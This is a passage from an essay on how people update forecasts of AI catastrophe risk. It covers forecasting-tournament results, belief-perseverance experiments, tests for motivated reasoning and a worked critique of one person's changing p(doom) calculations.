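| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four pieces of evidence should multiply the odds that the experts had the better picture of AI progress by a factor well above 1. The factor would be about 65 if the four were independent, but it is much smaller because the same improvements in language models lie behind all of them.

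The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions. Both had been too hopeful about green technology, for example. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change. The sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly therefore worked well in general but badly on AI.

The institute found no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of the long-term risks. So neither the worried nor the sceptical can use this record to show that they have better judgment about catastrophe.

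The 2025 review includes no new risk forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the forecasters who had underestimated AI then raised their estimates of the risk. The best substitute is a newer panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with different people. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters forecast twice, about nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had started lower and moved about twice as far, as people should when their error was larger.

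In May and June 2026, the panel forecast harm from AI directly, rather than AI's effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. The median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put this at 62%, so superforecasters were no longer more sceptical than experts about smaller disasters.

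The summary gives only the experts' medians for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. These were 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If those were the only two possibilities, an expert with these estimates who raised the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 40% should raise their overall estimate from 2.8% to 5.2%. A superforecaster who came to expect much faster progress but didn't change their catastrophe estimate would have to explain why the speed of progress doesn't affect the risk.

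The sceptics in the 2023 project said in advance how much some developments would change their estimates. Their median estimate would be 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not. Progress in coding would make no difference. If they have kept their estimates since, they have done what they said they would, rather than making up an excuse afterwards.

But it fits badly with another of their arguments, that 2100 is too soon to expect AI dangerous enough to wipe out humanity. That argument depends on how fast AI progresses, and the sceptics have not become much better at judging this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had again underestimated it most. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported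 that by November 2026 some experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. A sceptic who in 2023 expected humans to remain the main force in the world until 2450 now has a good reason to reconsider.

### An evening at Harvard

People who are new to the subject respond to arguments more readily. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

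Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the anonymous survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies can develop it largely unimpeded. The survey set no deadline for this outcome. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%.

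The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was, because a median can jump a whole range when only a few people change their answers. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The worried group's median changed by about as much during eight weeks of debate, but in the opposite direction. Most people (61%) did not change their answer.

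| How much they had heard before | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This table is weak evidence that experts are stubborn. People who had heard little had the most to learn, and only ten people described themselves as experts, two of whom changed their answers.

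The answers before the talk raise a different doubt, because people who had heard little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as people who had heard a great deal. The newcomers could hardly have based their 50% on arguments they barely knew. Their estimate may have come from news reports, films, or whatever made them want to attend a talk on a book with that title. Someone who reaches 50% this way and then learns the arguments may later believe that they based the estimate on the arguments.

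The study has other weaknesses, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. One of the two also gave the talk, and people who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to agree. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted a month.

### When the evidence goes away

In both studies, people heard arguments from someone else, but the stability test concerns people who lose an argument they relied on for their estimate. A sceptic who listens to a worried researcher for eight weeks and remains unconvinced has not lost such an argument, and has no reason to change their estimate. To learn what happens when people do lose one, researchers need to give them evidence, let them form a belief, and then withdraw the evidence.

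In Anderson, Lepper and Ross's 1980 experiments, each participant read about only two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, and saw each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. Some participants read cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. The researchers asked some participants to write down why risk-taking and success might be connected in the way their cases suggested. The two groups kept their opposite beliefs even after learning that the cases were fictitious, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance.

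The results suggested that perseverance happens partly because people think of explanations for what they read. If someone has reasoned that a cautious firefighter would hesitate at a burning door, that still seems true to them after the cases are discredited.

The belief then rests on a new basis, which may be a real reason. But the invented cases determined which reasons the person looked for. Given the opposite cases, the same person would have worked out that a reckless firefighter gets trapped, and found that just as convincing.

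Perseverance is common, but people can often overcome it when someone shows them how. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them false scores. Some heard that they had got 24 out of 25 right, others only 10. After learning that the scores were false, the students still partly held the opinions of their own ability that the scores had given them. But the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how a false impression can outlast its evidence. In 1982, Anderson found that beliefs about the firefighters persisted less if people had to explain how the opposite could be true.

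The experiments also differ from disputes about AI in two ways. The participants had held their beliefs for less than an hour and had no career or friendships that depended on those beliefs, so a real dispute could easily produce more perseverance. But arguments about AI are seldom entirely made up. When a researcher stops expecting a sudden jump in AI ability, some of what they learned while thinking about it may still be sound.

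Maria could be in that position. While explaining in 2016 why a sudden jump would be dangerous, she would have thought about careless companies and slow regulators, and she would have kept those concerns after she stopped expecting a jump. Tom would have collected examples of overhyped inventions while explaining why dangerous AI was a century away. Either of them could change arguments and keep the same estimate without having a motive to keep it. But if Maria had spent those years explaining why a jump would be harmless, she might now have an equally good set of reasons for an estimate of 5%.

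## What would tell honest stability from conclusion-first reasoning

Maria's unchanged 20% could come from habit, evidence she can't describe, several good reasons or a wish not to back down. We can't tell which from the number alone. The rules of probability don't settle it either, because they allow a person to keep the same estimate for any length of time.

### A flat estimate breaks no rule

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) describes a way to check whether people change their minds too much or too little, without knowing what evidence they saw. A person's movement is the sum of the squared changes in their credence. Their uncertainty at a credence *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If someone updates rationally, their expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

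Suppose you are about to toss two fair coins and want to know the chance of two heads. You start at 25%, so your uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, you drop to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, you rise to 50% and then go to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The first coin is equally likely to land either way, so your expected movement is 3/16.

Suppose Maria says 20% every year until she learns the answer. There is an 80% chance that she drops to 0%, a squared change of 0.04, and a 20% chance that she jumps to 100%, a squared change of 0.64. Her expected movement is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Her initial uncertainty was 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.16, so she passes. Tom passes too if he says 1% until the end.

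One person's record can show that their estimates moved too much, but not that they moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election if he avoids a gaffe until polling day and lose otherwise. Suppose there are 100 days left and he has a 50% chance of avoiding one. Each day without a gaffe raises an observer's estimate of his chance of winning by less than one percentage point. If he wins, the observer has gone from 50% to 100% with a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of about 0.003, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.25. A rational observer will end up with a record like this half the time.

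Showing that estimates move too little therefore takes many questions with known answers, more than anyone will ever have about whether AI caused a catastrophe. In the most cautious version of the test, even 20 questions that each start at 50% are too few to set any lower limit. With 200, the expected movement is 50, and only a total below about 15 would be suspicious.

Where researchers do have enough answers, they usually find that people change their estimates too much. In a 2019 draft paper, Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters' predictions of nearly 300 political events and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, in betting and in financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and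 too little to strong evidence. An honest person may therefore overreact to headlines but change their estimate too little when their main argument fails.

An observer should be suspicious when an estimate stays fixed even though the person's own account implies that it should move. Suppose Maria had said in 2016 that the risk was 30% with a sudden jump and 10% without one. If she later ruled out the jump and stayed at 20%, she would break no general rule, but she would contradict her own account unless she could name something else that had raised her estimate.

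### Failing to move before the evidence arrives

In his essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith describes the related fault of keeping an estimate fixed now while expecting to change it later. Writing in 2023, he imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, would be "scary smart", and who put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. That person should already put the overall chance at 42%. But the model is hard to picture, so they go by gut feeling, aren't alarmed and say 10%.

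Carlsmith shows what this could cost. Suppose the person guesses, from a distance, that a scary-smart GPT-6 would put them at only 20%. They agree that, if it does turn out that way, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 after a catastrophe. When they meet the model, their estimate jumps to 50%, and they have to sell for $30 something they now value at $50. (He ignores the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

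An observer can check for this fault before any argument fails, and worried people can commit it too. Suppose Maria puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 70% chance that control methods will keep working for the next five years, which would lower her estimate to 5%, and a 30% chance that they won't, which would raise it to 40%. Her estimate today should be 15.5%, the average of the two weighted by their chances.

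People can sometimes reasonably expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, you have a 10% chance of dying, so your risk is 8%. A mile before any waterfall would appear, you will pass a sign if there isn't one. You will probably see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, but expecting this is consistent with an estimate of 8% now, because there is also a 20% chance that you will see the sign and drop to zero. Someone who expects powerful AI but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position. But the missing sign justifies a rise of only two percentage points, so if your estimate jumps to 50% when you don't see it, your 8% was probably wrong.

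A sceptic may also distrust their future fear. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will overestimate the risk of a crash once on the plane, and who shouldn't raise their estimate now. He trusts his own future judgment of AI more than that, but says this is a judgment call. If Tom wants to use this defence, he should say so before the frightening model arrives, and he should be just as ready to distrust any future relief.

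### Five better tests

Observers can learn more by questioning people before an argument fails than by watching their estimates afterwards. The table lists five things to check and what each explanation of a fixed estimate predicts for them.

| What to check | Tacit evidence | Independent or offsetting reasons | Shared core | Conclusion-first reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the person says they would hold if an argument failed | Almost the same as now | Somewhat different | Different only if the argument affected the number | Often very different, but the change never comes |
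| Ranking of arguments before anyone challenges them | All below a general impression | Weight spread over several | Core first, details lower | The failed argument drops in rank afterwards |
| Response to good and bad news | Both move the estimate | Both move it | Both move it if they concern the core | Only welcome news counts |
| When the replacement argument appeared | Often after the failure | Independent reasons before, offsetting ones at any time | Core before, new details after | After, in a search that stops at the old number |
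| Actions and plans | May stay the same | Follow the remaining reasons | Change in detail | Keep serving the motive |

Stating an estimate in advance is the most useful of these checks, and participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did it for their cruxes. Suppose Maria had said in 2016 that she would drop to 12% without a sudden jump. Her 20% in 2026 would then be much stronger evidence of conclusion-first reasoning than an unexplained fixed estimate, because few honest people would announce a large fall and then not move at all. If she had said 19% instead, her listeners would have known in advance that the jump was not what worried her. Since people tend to underreact to strong evidence, a fall to 15% after predicting 12% should still count in her favour.

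Ranking arguments beforehand stops people from reweighting them to suit the result. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes a 2002 experiment in which Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner asked people to assess college applicants and then rank the admission criteria. When a Black applicant was strong in either school results or test scores but weaker in the other, participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rank the weaker one as more important. Either ranking looked reasonable by itself. In the same way, Maria might call the sudden jump her main argument in 2016 and a side issue in 2026.

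For news, the observer can check whether the possible rises and falls in an estimate balance once weighted by their probability, as in the crux questions. If Maria thinks there is a 25% chance that next year's safety tests will go badly and raise her estimate from 20% to 26%, good results have to lower it to 18%. A two-point drop is easy to overlook, but ten equally informative and independent good results should take her to about 6%. If she is still at 20% after them, she has not been counting good news. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, "but only a priori arguments for comfort". Anyone who reasons like that can only become more worried in response to events. Tom would be making the same mistake in the other direction if he counted every quiet year as evidence of safety and dismissed every accident as a one-off.

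The date of the replacement argument is weaker evidence. Le Verrier reasonably looked for Neptune only after his predictions for Uranus had failed. How the person searched matters more. A fair search for new considerations usually turns up some on each side, so an observer can ask Maria what she found that pointed towards safety, and why she stopped looking when she did.

Actions can show whether a person believes their new argument. If Maria now fears that companies will gradually hand over control, she should care more about rules for those companies and less about how to contain a single machine that suddenly becomes powerful. When Tom thought dangerous AI was a century away, he had a reason to ignore safety research. Now that he says it is near but easy to control, he should support at least some work on controlling it. If he still opposes all funding for that work, he is probably still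 reasoning from his old argument.

Unchanged plans are weaker evidence of how someone reasons when many estimates would justify the same plan. Liam Robins has said he would support much the same policies, such as public funding for safety research and better security at AI companies, whether the risk was 1%, 15% or 80%.

### From 37.5% to 3.38% to 17.42%

Robins has published enough figures for others to check how his estimate works. His 11 claims came from Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks that anyone who doesn't expect catastrophe must accept at least one of them. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), the claims alone gave Robins a 30.6% chance of catastrophe by 2040. He then read an Anthropic study of models that misbehaved while acting as agents, and cut his estimate of the chance that AI will be aligned without special effort from 40% to 15%. This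 raised the chance of catastrophe to about 37.5%.

Each time, he multiplied the result by three factors: 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. Their product is 0.09, which reduces 37.5% to 3.38%.

| Date | From the 11 claims | Adjustment | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
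| 12 June 2025 | 30.6% | × 0.09 | 2.76% |
| 23 June 2025 | 37.5% | × 0.09 | 3.38% |
| July 2025 | 38% | × 0.224 | 8% |
| August 2026 | 42.2% | 60% weight on superforecasters | 17.42% |

Robins called his three numbers Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them when he should have multiplied the odds. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6. Multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, so with his own factors he should have reached a probability of about 5.1%, not 3.38%.

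In his July 2025 debate *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira asked Robins to ignore the mathematics and give his intuitive estimate. Robins said 3%. He could see why this might look like motivated reasoning, but he thought the three factors had shaped his intuition, because he had already been thinking in similar terms. By the end of the debate, he had weakened all three factors, which raised the calculated figure to 8%, but he said his gut feeling was about 5%. If the factors had produced the feeling, it should have risen about as much as the calculated figure. This is only weak evidence against his explanation, since feelings may take longer to change than calculations.

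The first factor shows how a discount can outlast its justification. Shapira pointed out that people will always find that humanity has survived so far, whether or not it is about to die out. Robins agreed that the discount was probably not a proper Bayes factor, but only raised it from 0.75 to 0.8. He removed it a year later.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins compared his new estimate with the 3.38% and left out the 8%. The 11 claims now gave 42.2%. The old adjustment would have reduced that to 3.8%, so a year of news about AI had added less than half a percentage point. Nearly all the rest of the rise came from a new adjustment, as Robins says himself. He dropped the first and third factors and averaged his 42.2% with the superforecasters' 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050. He gave their figure a weight of 60% and his own 40%, which comes to about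 17.4%.

He admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would have given about 4.9%. The choice between two reasonable averaging methods therefore affected his estimate far more than everything he had learned about the 11 claims.

An overall adjustment can still be good practice, because a list of claims always leaves something out and disagreement from people with good forecasting records is evidence. The adjustment corrects the model if its size is based on something other than the result. For example, Robins could have looked up how far similar calculations had missed in the past and fixed his discount before combining the claims. Someone who sees the result, dislikes it and adds discounts until it looks right is protecting a conclusion.

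One way to tell these apart is to ask what Robins would have done if the 11 claims had given 3%. The same three factors would have cut that to 0.27%. If he wouldn't have felt the need to apply them then, he was using them to reach a number he already had in mind. Shapira made a similar point by proposing a factor for the mass extinctions in Earth's past, which would have raised the estimate. Robins replied that he had chosen his three because they seemed the most relevant, not because they lowered the result.

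Robins does well on some of the other tests. In the debate, he said he would weaken the third factor if people inside AI companies began to sound worried. By 2026 many had, and he dropped it. He also responded to good news, raising the chance he gave of people stopping a misaligned AI in time from 20% to 30% after AI incidents that fell short of catastrophe prompted companies and officials to respond. But every change to his adjustment raised the final estimate, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether he would have re-examined it if he had become less worried.

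### What the tests can miss

People who know about these tests can prepare for them. Maria could say in advance that each of her arguments is very weak evidence, so that her estimate would barely fall if one failed. An observer can check whether arguments that weak could support her estimate. To get from 10% to 20% with arguments that each have a Bayes factor of 1.02, she would need 41 of them. If she has three, most of that increase rests on something she hasn't mentioned. She could also list thirty arguments early on and later point to whichever survived, or define failure so strictly that no argument ever fails. Naming a judge in advance would help with overly strict definitions, if both sides could agree on one.

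Changes in very small estimates can be hard to interpret. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the chance that the next US president will be a potato. They say 1 in 10⁵⁰ and then, a moment later, 1 in 10⁴⁰. Their odds have changed by a factor of ten billion, not because they learned something or reasoned badly, but because they never had a precise credence. A sceptic who says one in a million today and one in ten thousand tomorrow may be in the same position, so observers shouldn't read much into changes in odds that the person has hardly thought about.

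A single number also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) shows that an estimate of 25% can describe very different states of knowledge. One person may have strong evidence on both sides, with a weight of 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against, and none left for ignorance. Another may have very little evidence, with a weight of 0.001 for catastrophe, 0.003 against, and the remaining 0.996 assigned to ignorance.

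How much a new piece of evidence should move an estimate depends on how much evidence is already behind it. Suppose two people are studying a strange die. One has seen 4 rolls and the other 1,000, and each has seen a star on a quarter of them. If both estimate the chance of a star from its share of the rolls so far, one more star raises the first person's estimate to 40% and leaves the second's at about 25%. A fixed estimate is therefore more surprising from someone who has little evidence. It can also hide progress, because a person may spend ten years replacing guesses with solid evidence and end up at the same number. Lohn suggests asking people separately how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

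The tests would do harm if they made people stick to their old statements. Carlsmith warns against letting an earlier number get in the way of a better one. When he raised his own estimate, he preferred to say "oops" rather than look for new evidence large enough to justify the change. If Maria announced in 2016 that she would lower her estimate to 12% and now sees that 5% would be right, she should say 5%.

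### When a motivated argument deserves a hearing

Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe rationalization as a kind of conclusion-first reasoning. A person favours a conclusion because of something other than good evidence, such as self-interest, and the same thing then distorts their search for reasons. In one of their examples, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, and tells herself that he is a fool, that his newspapers have been wet and that everyone does the same. If she had seen someone else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

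To recognise rationalization, Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether the person would have stayed about as confident without the arguments they gave, and whether they would have found those arguments good enough if they had not wanted the conclusion. The first question is close to the stability test. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that neither question is decisive, because even a strongly motivated person may give up when they can't find a plausible argument, and someone who habitually rationalizes will sometimes come across an argument that would convince anybody.

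Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is not always a fault either. If ice cream manufacturers published a study showing that ice cream adds three years to your life, you would be right to assume it was flawed and then look for the flaw. A person can also start with a biased belief and later hold it for good reasons, as Tom may have done. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this "basis shifting".

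Observers have biases too. People notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, and looking for it in themselves can make them more confident that they have none. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that assuming other people are rationalizing can itself be a rationalization, because it gives us an excuse to dismiss what they say. If Maria points to Tom's shares and Tom points to Maria's career, each gains a reason to distrust the other, and neither has to answer the other's arguments. The accusation is also too easy to make, since almost everyone who has thought hard about AI has something to gain or lose from being right.

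Schwitzgebel and Ellis think rationalization does more harm than good, though they consider two defences of it. A community may benefit from stubborn advocates who make the best case they can for unpopular views. The origin of an idea may also not matter if other people can test it. For example, it would not matter that a chemist had dreamed the structure of benzene if the evidence then supported it. But they argue that rationalizers become overconfident, and that refuting the reasons they give is often pointless because their real reason stays hidden. Critics may also fail to reject the bad arguments, because the quality of a philosophical argument is hard to judge and a whole community may share a bias.

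Arguments about AI catastrophe are much harder to test than a claim about benzene, so both the defence and the objection apply to them. A motivated argument still deserves an answer. The motive matters only when a listener has to decide how far to trust the person's estimate, or their claims about things nobody else can check. A motivated outsider can even be more worth hearing when a group shares a bias. If most people who study AI risk were already worried when they arrived, as Garfinkel suspected, they may examine reassuring arguments more harshly than alarming ones. Tom, who has shares, may then be the first to notice a flaw in an alarming argument. Similarly, Maria may notice what her colleagues have missed inside an AI company, where most people would like the product to be safe.
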